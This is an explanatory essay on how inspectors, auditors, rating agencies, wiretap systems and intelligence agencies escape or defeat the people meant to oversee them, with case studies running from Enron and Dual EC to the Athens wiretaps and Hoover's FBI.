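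Pollution is also unusually easy to re-check. A second engineer can sample the same chimney a week later and compare the result with a legal limit. Someone auditing a company's accounts may have to judge what a twenty-year contract is worth, and another accountant could honestly disagree. Learning a large company's books takes time, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that assigned financial auditors might need to stay for more than a year. The experiment is strong evidence that letting the inspected party choose and pay the checker can corrupt reports, but it does not measure how much this happens in accounting or finance.

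In *The plumbing of third party audits* (2017), the blogger gulzar05 raises a further, practical objection, arguing that auditing the auditors takes more effort than weak public agencies can sustain, especially without keen researchers to supervise it. The economists tentatively estimated costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but warned that re-checkers might start colluding with auditors over time. In 2015, Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that India's national rules of August 2025 also provide for random assignment, and lists the auditors' independence and the funding among the matters still to be settled.

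### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, for about 16 years. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting and tax advice. Senior Andersen partners met in February 2001 to consider whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an email recording the meeting, they discussed Enron's aggressive accounting and its dealings with partnerships run by its finance chief, Andrew Fastow. They also thought that fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year, and they kept Enron as a client.

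Carl Bass, a member of the group at Andersen that ruled on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off its work for Enron.

Enron had used the partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. In November 2001 it admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million, and in December it filed for bankruptcy, then the largest in American history. An inquiry for Enron's board found that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on deals with Fastow's partnerships and a related one. Andersen's auditors were therefore checking transactions that their own firm had helped design.

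Andersen removed Bass at Enron's request, which is strong evidence of capture. But Enron also deceived its auditors, as Boeing later deceived the FAA. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that Enron had hidden a side agreement that would have changed the accounting for one partnership.

It is also unclear whether consulting fees did more harm than the audit fee, which alone gave Andersen plenty to lose. In a 2002 study of financially distressed companies, the accounting researcher Mark DeFond and two colleagues found that auditors who earned more from non-audit services were no less likely to warn that a client might fail.

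### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, with AAA as the top grade. Investors used to buy ratings by subscription. In 1970 the agencies began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, as the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recounts in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011). The think tank Demos attributes the change to photocopiers, which had made it easy for investors to read ratings without paying, and to regulators, who had made ratings so important that issuers could not do without them.

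In the early 2000s, banks bundled thousands of home loans into mortgage-backed securities and sold them in slices. Investors in the top slice were paid first, so it looked very safe. The lower slices were harder to sell, and banks rebundled many of them into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), most of which also received AAA ratings.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, concluded that CDOs had transformed the mortgage market by creating new demand for the lower slices. Moody's, one of the two largest rating agencies, gave AAA ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Only six private companies in the United States held that rating in early 2010. Moody's revenue from rating such products rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities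 it had rated AAA in 2006, and cut 73 per cent of them to junk.

The Senate investigators found that Moody's and its main rival, Standard & Poor's, had each rated more than 10,000 mortgage-backed securities in 2006 and 2007. On one day in January 2008, Standard & Poor's downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 of these securities and 1,900 CDOs. According to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis*, the investigators also found that the agencies knew in 2006 that defaults on risky mortgages were rising but kept giving investment-grade ratings for another six months.

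The agencies could have made bad forecasts even if fees had not corrupted their ratings. Their models made too little allowance for a nationwide fall in house prices, but many investors who were risking their own money made the same mistake. A downgrade also does not always lead to a loss. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig later calculated that AAA mortgage securities issued without a government guarantee had lost an average of only 2.3 per cent by the end of 2013.

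Comparisons between raters with different incentives are stronger evidence, and Duflo and colleagues cite two. John Griffin and Dragon Tang found that one agency's surveillance team, which monitored existing ratings, judged CDOs more accurately than the team that dealt with paying customers. The gap between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed most where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Fees therefore probably made ratings more generous, though neither study shows how much of the mortgage disaster the fees caused.

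### Why reputation did not keep them honest

Defenders of these arrangements argue that an inspector sells credibility and would be foolish to risk it for one client. The American judge Frank Easterbrook used this reasoning in 1990 to reject a claim that an accounting firm had joined in a client's fraud. He wrote that the firm's fees for two years of audits were far less than it would lose if people thought it covered up fraud. The fees Enron paid Andersen in 2000 were likewise less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue.

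The argument depends on how likely the checker is to be caught. Suppose leniency towards one client earns an audit firm $10 million a year, and a scandal would cost it $1 billion. Leniency is profitable if the yearly chance of a scandal is below 1 per cent. The partner in charge of the account has even more reason to be lenient, because losing the client could end his career, while his colleagues would bear most of the cost of a scandal.

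Andersen's reputation also survived earlier warnings. In June 2001 the firm paid a $7 million penalty over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company that had greatly overstated its profits, but most of its clients stayed. They left in 2002, after prosecutors charged the firm over its staff's destruction of Enron documents. The damage to Andersen's reputation came too late to protect Enron's shareholders. A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, long after the firm had stopped auditing public companies.

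In Gujarat, some auditors seem to have benefited from a reputation for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues could measure the accuracy of 17 auditors in the ordinary system. Fifteen reported less pollution, on average, than the re-checks found, though the most accurate showed no bias. Better auditors seemed to earn more, and their clients faced fewer costly penalties. The likely reason is that cleaner plants hired them to reassure the Board. The dirtiest plants, whose readings mattered most, had no use for an honest auditor. With so few auditors these results are imprecise, but they suggest how honest and dishonest auditors can coexist.

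Reputation restrained the rating agencies even less. Many banks and funds operated under rules that referred to ratings, so issuers had to buy ratings whether or not investors trusted the agencies. A bank that brought many deals to market could also take its business to a rival agency that rated more generously. The three largest agencies kept their dominance after the crash and still accounted for more than 90 per cent of outstanding ratings in the United States at the end of 2022.

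### What Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank changed

Congress responded to Enron and other accounting scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Until then, American auditors had largely policed themselves. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers, inspects and disciplines the firms that audit public companies, under SEC supervision. The Act also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, required a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, to hire the auditor, and required the lead partner on each audit to be replaced after five years.

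The company still pays its auditor and can keep the same firm indefinitely. Three former SEC chairmen urged Congress to make companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not require it.

Reform of the rating agencies went less far. In 2008 the agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge issuers for preliminary reviews of mortgage securities, so that an agency would be paid even if the issuer then chose a rival offering a higher rating. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set up an SEC office to examine the agencies every year and told regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. It also exposed agencies to lawsuits over ratings quoted in offering documents. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. This threatened to halt sales of some securities, so the SEC waived its requirement that the documents include ratings.

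The Senate had also voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to issuers of complex securities, much as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat. The final Dodd-Frank Act ordered a study of the idea instead, and the SEC never set up such a board. The Senate investigators later proposed that the SEC rank agencies by the accuracy of their ratings. Issuers still choose and pay the agencies. Banker & Tradesman noted in its coverage of the proposal that Dodd-Frank had done little about this conflict of interest.

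### Audit inspections in 2025 and 2026

PCAOB inspectors review a selection of audits each year, most of them chosen because they look risky. Their main measure is the share of these audits in which the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion, whether or not the company's accounts were wrong. For the four largest firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, this share rose from 12 per cent in 2020 to 26 per cent in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025.

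The figures below come from *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) and *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Audits with deficiencies | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Four largest US firms | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 48% | 33% |
| Foreign members of the global networks | 24% | 26% |

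EY's deficiency rate fell from 28 to 5 per cent in a year, which the firm credits to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) estimates that the four firms' combined rate would have been between 14 and 17 per cent if their earlier progress had continued. Since early 2025, the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The article suggests that the new board or the SEC removed findings that inspectors had proposed, but presents this as speculation.

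Enforcement has slackened. Cornerstone Research counted 28 completed disciplinary cases over audits in 2025 before the PCAOB's chair left in July, and only five in the rest of the year. The inspection results are harder to interpret. Smaller American firms also improved sharply, which counts against the regulator having favoured only the biggest firms but would fit a general relaxation. Elsewhere, results have worsened. In Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*, regulators from 52 jurisdictions report findings in 35 per cent of the audits they inspected at the six largest global networks, up from 26 per cent in 2022.

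The inspectors' draft reports would show whether anyone removed findings, but Sarbanes-Oxley keeps the drafts confidential. An audit firm may still disclose them to the directors who hire it, and Congress could probably demand them.

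## How have wiretapping systems been turned against the governments that ordered them?

Regulators, auditors and rating agencies fail when their staff start to favour the companies they check, but a wiretap can be turned against its owner by anyone else who learns to operate it. Since 2004, intruders have broken into tapping functions in Greek telephone exchanges, encryption devices made by the American company Juniper Networks, the systems US phone companies use for court-ordered taps, and a surveillance network belonging to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI).

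### How lawful interception works

Most countries let the police listen to a suspect's phone calls if a court approves, which engineers call lawful interception. Officers once attached wires to the suspect's line, but phone companies now do the work in software. An officer brings the company a warrant, its staff enter the suspect's number, and the telephone exchange sends the police a copy of each call without the callers noticing.

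In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires phone companies to build networks on which they can carry out wiretaps. The government designed this control system to restrain suspects, and the police and the phone company share the work of overseeing them.

An intruder in a wiretapping system can take the content of calls. Mobile phones encrypt calls over the radio link, but the calls usually cross the phone company's own exchanges unencrypted. The intruder can also take the list of numbers under surveillance, which shows whom the government suspects.

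### The Athens affair

In 2004 and 2005, intruders tapped about 100 phones on the network of Vodafone Greece, then the country's largest mobile phone company. Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the operation in *The Athens Affair*, partly from hundreds of pages of testimony to a parliamentary committee.

Vodafone used exchanges made by the Swedish company Ericsson, whose lawful interception system had two parts. One part, inside the exchange, copied the calls. The other was a management program in which staff entered each warrant and which recorded every request. An auditor could compare the requests with the taps running, and a tap without a request would be a strong sign of abuse.

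In early 2003, a routine upgrade installed the call-copying part of the lawful interception option on Vodafone's exchanges, although the company had not bought that option. The exchanges could now tap phones, but the upgrade did not include the management program, so Vodafone lacked the usual means of checking whether they were doing so.

Starting in June 2004, somebody registered fourteen prepaid mobile phones. Between 4 and 10 August, just before the Athens Olympics opened, the intruders installed their own software in three exchanges. Whenever a targeted phone made or received a call, the exchange sent a copy to one of the prepaid phones. The targets included Prime Minister Costas Karamanlis and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, senior naval staff, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. Nobody has found any recordings, so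 it is unclear how many calls anyone heard.

The intruders' program had about 6,500 lines of code and altered 29 of the exchange's roughly 1,760 blocks of software. It stored the tapped numbers in its own area of memory, so they never appeared in the exchange's official register of taps. It removed itself from the list of running programs and probably faked the codes that technicians use to check whether software has changed. If the intruders typed a harmless command followed by six spaces, the exchange stopped logging and they could adjust the taps without leaving a record.

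On 24 January 2005, an update to the intruders' program interfered with text messages from another phone company, and an exchange automatically reported the failures. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate. Ericsson's engineers searched the exchanges' regular memory backups and found first the tapped numbers, then the program. They told Vodafone on 4 March. Vodafone's chief executive, Giorgos Koronias, ordered the program's removal on 8 March and informed the government two days later.

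If the program had kept running, the police might have located the prepaid phones while someone was using them. Prevelakis and Spinellis think that disabling it almost certainly alerted the intruders. Their timeline, however, shows no calls from the prepaid phones after 4 March, three days before Vodafone's technicians isolated the program. The intruders may therefore have learned of the discovery earlier, perhaps from someone inside one of the companies.

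Much of the other evidence disappeared. The exchanges kept their transaction logs for only five days, to leave room for billing data. In July 2005 Vodafone upgraded two of the three servers that controlled access to the exchanges, which wiped their records, and it destroyed an exchange's visitor books under its normal retention policy. Greece's communications privacy authority fined the company €76 million in December 2006.

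The Greek government had not exactly ordered the interception function that intruders used against it. Ericsson had built the function for phone companies in general, and Vodafone received it before Greece had rules for using it. A presidential decree setting out procedures for lawful interception took effect only on 10 March 2005, the day ministers learned of the taps.

### Who tapped the Greek government?

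The intruders needed rare expertise, but people in Athens had it. Intracom Telecom, a Greek company, had written much of Ericsson's software for these exchanges for years, and one of the affected exchanges was on Intracom's site. According to a state report, the last person to access the exchange before the text messages failed had a visitor's badge. Prevelakis and Spinellis still found no conclusive evidence of inside help.

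Suspicion also fell on Costas Tsalikidis, who managed network planning at Vodafone. His mother found him dead in his flat the day after Koronias ordered the program's removal. In 2006, Greek prosecutors found no sign of a crime against him, though they linked his death to the wiretapping. In *Case of Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had not investigated the death effectively. A third Greek inquiry followed, and The Press Project, a Greek news site, called the death a murder in its headline about the inquiry. Nobody has established whether Tsalikidis helped the intruders, discovered them or had nothing to do with them.

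More evidence points to American intelligence. Greek investigators traced the wiretapping to the US embassy, and in February 2015 Greece issued an international arrest warrant for William George Basil, a CIA officer who had worked there. *A Death in Athens* (The Intercept, 2015) gives a fuller account from an unnamed former senior US intelligence official. He said the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had installed taps with the Greek government's approval to protect the Olympics and had promised to remove them afterwards. Instead, he said, the NSA secretly turned them back on and aimed them at Greek leaders, without telling even the CIA's chief in Athens. Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA at the time, declined to discuss the matter.

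This account depends heavily on one anonymous source and does not fit all the known dates. According to the European Court of Human Rights, the Greek minister of public order announced in 2006 that the tapping of officials had begun in June 2004, two months before the Games. Prevelakis and Spinellis put the first entry of target numbers at 9 to 11 August, before the opening ceremony. If those numbers already included politicians, the eavesdroppers did not wait for the Olympics to end to target them. The evidence suggests that US intelligence was responsible but does not prove it.

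If the official was right, the Greek government itself had let the eavesdroppers in, and the Athens wiretapping was more like a trusted contractor secretly keeping its access than a break-in by outsiders.

### A swapped constant at Juniper

Juniper's NetScreen devices encrypted traffic between sites such as a company's offices, and their users included the US federal government. Encryption depends on random numbers, and anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys. From 2008 the devices produced these numbers with Dual EC, a generator that the NSA had designed and the US standards agency, NIST, had published.

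Dual EC uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve on which mathematicians have defined a way to add points together. To multiply a point by a number is to add it to itself that many times. This is easy to do, but nobody knows a practical way to start from the two points and recover the number. The generator holds a secret number s. Slightly simplified, each step works like this:

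output = sQ

next secret = sP

An outsider who sees the output cannot work out s. But suppose someone knows a number d such that P = dQ. Multiplying the output by d gives

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

This is the generator's next secret, so that person can predict everything it will produce from then on.

The same pattern holds for ordinary numbers. Let Q be 5 and d be 3, so that P is 15. If s is 7, the output is 7 times 5, or 35, and the next secret is 7 times 15, or 105, which is also 3 times 35. Anyone could find d here by dividing 15 by 5, but that division is impractical on the curve, so in practice only someone who used d to create the points knows it. The real generator also drops 2 of the 32 bytes in each output, which leaves an eavesdropper with 65,536 possibilities, few enough for a computer to try easily.

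Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out the weakness in Dual EC in 2007. In 2013 The New York Times, drawing on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, strongly implied that the NSA had put it there deliberately. NIST then withdrew its recommendation of the algorithm.

Juniper assured its customers that they were safe because its devices used Juniper's own Q instead of NIST's and passed Dual EC's output through a second generator. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) reverse-engineered dozens of versions of the software and found that neither measure could be relied on. Juniper had offered no evidence that nobody knew d, the secret number corresponding to its Q, and a programming error meant that the second generator never ran. The 2008 release had also lengthened a random number that the devices send openly at the start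 of each connection from 20 bytes to 32, which is above the minimum of 26 that an eavesdropper needs.

Sometime before the autumn of 2012, someone gained access to Juniper's source code and replaced its Q with another. The only other change needed was to the expected answer in a self-test. Whoever knew the d for the new Q could now decrypt customers' traffic, and anyone who had known the old d no longer could. The output looked as random as before, so testing it would not have revealed the switch. Juniper announced in December 2015 that an internal review had found unauthorised code. Checkoway and colleagues then bought a device, installed a Q for which they knew d, and decrypted its connections from recorded traffic.

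It is less certain that Juniper's original Q was an access point for anyone. Juniper never explained how it generated Q or why it adopted Dual EC, even when members of Congress asked about the incident. In 2021 Bloomberg News reported, citing people familiar with the events, that the US Defense Department had made some contracts depend on Dual EC and that a Chinese hacking group had replaced Q. If so, a foreign power took over an access point that the US government had asked for. Without Bloomberg's sources, the published analysis shows only that the design would have allowed such a takeover.

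### Salt Typhoon and the wiretap lists

In 2024, US investigators found hackers inside the networks of American phone companies. US officials attribute the intrusions to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that at least nine providers were breached, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. The hackers targeted the phones of senior politicians, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. A spokesman for China's embassy in Washington called the allegations "unfounded speculation", according to ComplexDiscovery's *FBI Classifies Suspected Chinese Breach of Wiretap Surveillance System as ‘Major Incident’*.

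The hackers also reached the systems that CALEA requires phone companies to have for carrying out court-ordered taps. The public record is much thinner than in the Athens affair and does not establish how many surveillance orders the hackers saw or whether they altered any.

Even a brief look at such a list would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Suppose the service has ten agents in the United States and finds three of their numbers on the list. It can withdraw those three, or have them hold misleading conversations for the FBI to overhear. It also learns that the other seven are probably safe to use.

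The group does not seem to have broken in through the wiretap systems. In August 2025 American and allied security agencies reported that Chinese state hackers, including this group, had got into networks largely through publicly known flaws in equipment. Two former officials told Gallagher that the group had not broken in through SS7, an old and insecure protocol that phone networks use to communicate with each other, though one said it had used SS7 for early reconnaissance. CALEA therefore probably did not cause the break-ins, though it did ensure that hackers who got inside a phone company would find wiretap systems there.

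### The breach of the FBI's own network

On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating abnormal activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance. The intruders had bypassed its security controls by using a commercial internet provider's infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on Justice Department notices to Congress. On 23 March the department classified the breach as a "major incident", a legal category for breaches likely to harm national security or to expose large amounts of personal information.

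The system stored the numbers a suspect's phone had called or received calls from, but not the content of the calls. The intruders probably obtained the phone numbers of people the FBI was monitoring, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026). An FBI spokesperson confirmed that the intruders had gained access through a third party.

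The Wall Street Journal reported that investigators suspected a link to China. Nextgov/FCW could not confirm this, and the notice to Congress named no culprit. In December 2026, US officials told The New York Times that they suspected hackers tied to China of using AI tools to breach several agencies' networks, including sensitive ones at the FBI and CIA (AsiaOne, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026).

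The FBI breach is weaker evidence against built-in access than it may seem, because the FBI would have to keep records of whom it is watching even if no phone network had a tapping function. The breach does show that a list of surveillance targets can leak from the government as well as from a phone company.

### Outsiders and surveillance targets

Wiretapping systems are sometimes taken over by people they were not meant to watch. In Athens, the main suspects, whether they worked for a foreign agency or a Greek company, were outsiders who saw a chance to listen to the government. None was an ordinary target of the Greek police.

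Salt Typhoon was different, if US officials are right that Chinese intelligence was behind it. The FBI is responsible for catching foreign spies, so Chinese intelligence is one of the parties that American wiretaps exist to restrain. By reaching the wiretap systems, the hackers let a surveillance target see the surveillance directed at it. The same would be true of the 2026 breach if China was responsible.

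This comes closer to capture than the Athens affair, because the restrained party acted deliberately and the control system became less useful to its designer. But it falls short of Carpenter and Moss's definition. The FBI did not start serving Chinese interests, and nobody has shown that the hackers redirected its investigations. They may have found a way to evade surveillance without influencing whom the FBI watched. It would have been much closer to capture if they had deleted their own agents from the list or fed the FBI false conversations for years.

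The two kinds of intruder also call for different defences. If the phones at both ends encrypt a prime minister's calls, an outsider who breaks into the exchange can't understand them. But encryption doesn't stop a surveillance target from stealing the list of monitored numbers, which exists whether or not the police can understand the calls. Keeping fewer copies of the list and giving fewer people and contractors access to it protects better against that theft. Insiders remain a danger, since some intelligence agencies have spied on their own overseers.

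### Does the fault lie in the access or in its security?

Since 2014, American law enforcement officials have warned that they are "going dark". More people now use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, so police can't read the messages they intercept. The officials want companies to build into their products a way for the companies to decrypt messages when a court orders it.

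Computer scientists have mostly opposed such "exceptional access", arguing that an access point works for anyone who holds the key, whatever its designer intended. The NSA uses the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for the hope that only it can use an access point. In 1993 it introduced Clipper, an encryption system that kept a copy of each user's key in a form only the US government was supposed to unlock.

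Critics of these schemes had worried mainly that someone would steal the government's keys. Checkoway and colleagues use the Juniper case to show another danger. The attackers there did not have to steal a key, because they could alter the access point to accept their own. Adding an access point to a product without one usually requires extensive changes, which reviewers may notice. Changing the key to an existing access point took little more than a new constant, and the change went unnoticed for more than three years.

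The Athens affair supports the argument less strongly. The built-in copying function saved the intruders a lot of work, but they still had to write thousands of lines of specialised code. People that skilled might have tapped the phones without that function.

Defenders of lawful access reply that poor security was at fault. The FBI says it supports strong encryption if it is "responsibly managed", meaning that the provider can still produce readable messages under a court order. On this view, a government can keep its access points but should protect them properly.

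Security was poor in several of these cases. Vodafone had a tapping function that it did not use and had no program to audit. An accredited laboratory certified Juniper's software without noticing that the second generator never ran. In June 2022 a report for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks. Gallagher found that CISA withheld the report from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing it earlier would have given Congress time to pass mandatory standards and prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks. That is speculative. Congress might not have acted, and the hackers are known to have used only one of the weaknesses in the report, which was not how they got in.

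The US government has since done little to require better security. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that CALEA obliged phone companies to secure their networks against intruders. Carriers' trade associations objected, and the commission withdrew the ruling that November. *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would set out good practices and offer independent certification. Phone companies could ignore both, even though CALEA still requires them to make tapping possible.

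Better security would probably have helped in every case, but it would not have been sufficient. The program Vodafone lacked might not have exposed the taps, because the intruders kept the tapped numbers out of the register it would have checked. Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend storing logs on a separate computer that an intruder in the exchange cannot alter, and this safeguard would have been harder to defeat. Juniper had used a certified random-number generator, run the recommended tests and added a second generator as a precaution, but all three safeguards failed. The FBI had strong reasons to protect its list of targets and still lost control of some of it.

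American officials gave mixed advice after Salt Typhoon. In December 2024, a CISA official urged people to use encrypted messaging and calls. An FBI official on the same press call also recommended encryption, but said it should be "responsibly managed."

Moss and Carpenter call capture strong if the public would be better off with no control at all, and their test is a useful way to frame this dispute. Wiretaps help catch criminals and spies, but the equipment also endangers customers under no suspicion. Nobody outside government can weigh the benefits against the harms, because so much about intelligence surveillance and its failures is secret.

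The case for keeping CALEA's tapping requirement for phone calls is probably stronger than the case for extending it to encrypted messages. Ordinary calls already cross a phone company's exchanges unencrypted, so removing the tapping function would make an intruder's work harder without making the calls safe. End-to-end encrypted messages are unreadable to an intruder inside the network, so exceptional access would create a new weakness.

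## Who oversees an intelligence agency that controls what its overseers see?

A government that relies on secret surveillance faces a threat from the agencies that carry it out, as well as from hackers, because those agencies control most of what ministers, judges and legislators learn about the surveillance. Safety regulators depend on companies for information too, but they can send an inspector to a rig, and workers or journalists may notice a problem. Hardly anyone outside an intelligence agency sees its work, and many of those who do would commit a crime by describing it.

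### The informer who ran the assassins

The Okhrana, the secret police of the Russian Empire, paid informers inside revolutionary groups. Yevno Azef offered his services in 1893, as a student in Germany, and informed for about fifteen years. He helped found the Socialist Revolutionary Party, and in 1903, after the police arrested his predecessor, he became head of its Combat Organisation, which assassinated officials. In July 1904 one of the party's terrorists used a bomb to kill Vyacheslav von Plehve, the interior minister, who was in charge of the police who were paying Azef.

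The police had few ways of checking on Azef. According to *The Azef Affair* (Badcock, 2000), a review of Anna Geifman's biography of him, they sent him abroad in 1902 because he was their only hope of tracking the revolutionaries in western Europe. The police could test his tips by making arrests, but they could not easily discover what he left out. When an attack succeeded, Azef might have organised it, not known about it, or given a warning that the police mishandled.

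A second informer can act as a check on the first, and the Okhrana had one in the party, Tatarov. In 1905 a veiled woman delivered an anonymous letter warning the revolutionaries about both Tatarov and Azef. According to *The Sherlock Holmes of the Revolution* (Kronenhitter, 1967), an article in the CIA's in-house journal, the party dismissed the accusation against Azef as a police trick. Azef, who knew that Tatarov was an informer, pressed for an inquiry into him and then proposed killing him, which the party did. The police lost a source who might have told them what Azef was doing.

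Vladimir Burtsev, a revolutionary journalist, eventually exposed Azef. He noticed that the police sooner or later arrested members of every team Azef worked with, but never Azef himself. During one wave of arrests in St Petersburg, he saw Azef riding through the city in an open cab. A defecting police agent told Burtsev about a highly placed informer code-named Raskin. In 1908 Burtsev arranged to run into a former police director, Alexei Lopukhin, on a German train, and Lopukhin told him that Azef was an informer.

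The party put Burtsev on trial for slander, and one of the three judges suggested that Burtsev kill himself. The party believed him only after Lopukhin repeated the story to a party envoy and added that Azef and his police handler had pressed him to retract it. In January 1909 the party's leaders voted to kill Azef, but he escaped to Germany. Even this part of the story comes largely from the revolutionaries, and *The Exposure of Azef, a Modern 'Judas'* gives reasons to think that they forced Lopukhin to give evidence.

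Historians disagree about whom Azef was really working for. In the traditional account, which JTA's *Aseff and the Early Revolution* follows, he helped plan Plehve's murder and hid the plot from the police. Geifman argues that he was never a double agent. In her view, he gave the police enough information to save Plehve and later took credit for attacks his deputy, Boris Savinkov, had organised. Badcock finds this mostly convincing but thinks Azef may have been complicit in some of the successful attacks.

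If Geifman is right, the police failed to use good information. If the traditional account is right, they were paying Azef while he deceived them. Even then, the Okhrana was not captured in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because he seems to have served himself rather than been won over by the revolutionaries. Historians cannot settle the matter even with both the police files and the party's own inquiry into Azef, and his handlers had to judge him without the party's side of the record.

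### J. Edgar Hoover and his overseers

J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its forerunner from 1924 until his death in 1972. He formally answered to the attorney general, and Congress approved his budget. In 1975 and 1976 the Senate's Church Committee investigated the American intelligence agencies and found that attorneys general, presidents and Congress had all failed to control the FBI's domestic spying.

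Hoover's files gave him influence over these overseers. The Church Committee's *Political Abuse of Intelligence Information* describes how FBI staff summarized what the Bureau knew about every newly elected governor and member of Congress. The division that kept these summaries used them for "congressional liaison", which its head said included "selling" hostile members of Congress on "liking the FBI". Many members believed the Bureau held damaging material about them. Hale Boggs, the Democratic leader in the House, said in 1971 that fear of surveillance could compromise a politician's freedom as effectively as surveillance itself.

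In the mid-1960s, a Senate subcommittee under Edward Long considered investigating the FBI's electronic eavesdropping. Agents compiled special memoranda on each of its six members, according to Time's *FBI*. The Church Committee found a 1966 FBI memorandum, apparently about the same subcommittee, that describes the chairman promising not to embarrass the Bureau and agreeing not to call FBI witnesses. This does not prove that anyone threatened him, but a politician who expects a threat may give in before anyone makes one, as in Dal Bó and Di Tella's model of capture.

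Hoover also did favours for presidents. Before the 1964 election, President Johnson's staff had the FBI search its files for everyone who worked in the Senate office of his opponent, Barry Goldwater. They later asked for information on seven senators who had criticised the bombing of North Vietnam. President Nixon's staff made similar requests, and Hoover often volunteered gossip. The Church Committee saw no party bias in this, and concluded that it strengthened the Bureau's position whichever party held power. Presidents who used such material had little reason to ask how the FBI collected it.

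Attorneys general could do little to verify the FBI's answers without its help. In 1964 a Washington bureau chief told Nicholas Katzenbach, then the acting attorney general, that the FBI had offered one of his reporters damaging recordings of Martin Luther King. Katzenbach confronted the official who had reportedly made such offers, but he denied it. Burke Marshall, who ran the Justice Department's civil rights division, passed on a similar complaint and learned that Hoover considered him a "damned liar".

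The same dependence weakened the department's inquiry into COINTELPRO, a set of secret programmes to disrupt communist groups, the Ku Klux Klan, black nationalists and the student left. The department waited until 1974 to investigate, three years after the programmes became public, and its investigators agreed to read FBI summaries instead of the original documents. One summary described a plan to send an anonymous letter to the leader of the Blackstone Rangers, a Chicago gang, meant to drive "a wedge" between the gang and the Black Panther Party. According to the original document, the letter would tell him that the Panthers had supposedly ordered his killing, and might lead to "reprisals".

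The FBI told the Church Committee that it had informed its superiors about some of these programmes. Its evidence that it had reported the operations against the Klan included one paragraph in a two-page 1965 letter about solving racial violence cases and a passing reference in a ten-page memorandum. Neither mentioned tactics such as writing to a Klansman's wife to break up his marriage. The Bureau did not claim outside approval for three other programmes. Its "Do Not File" procedure also let headquarters track sensitive operations while hiding them from the Justice Department.

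Some overseers knew a good deal and did not object. From 1958 Hoover told a House appropriations subcommittee about his efforts to disrupt the Communist Party, apparently in more detail than he gave the Justice Department or the White House. A senior FBI official recalled that the subcommittee's members made "no critical comment". When an interviewer asked its chairman, John Rooney, whether it was proper for the FBI to brief him on King from wiretaps and other sources, he answered, "Why not?" When one cabinet member was told that the CIA wanted to share a secret with him, which was that it was illegally opening people's mail, he said he would rather not know.

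The FBI's influence over Congress therefore partly fits the definition of capture. There is unusually direct evidence that the Bureau worked to win over or discourage the people who were supposed to check it. But Hoover was popular, and many legislators wanted a tough campaign against communists and radicals, so they might have been just as lenient if he had kept no files on them.

In March 1971, burglars exposed the FBI's COINTELPRO programmes by taking documents from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sending copies to newspapers. Hoover ended the programmes the following month. The Church Committee found that public exposure had been the most effective way to stop abuses across the intelligence agencies, though some officials had ended improper operations themselves.

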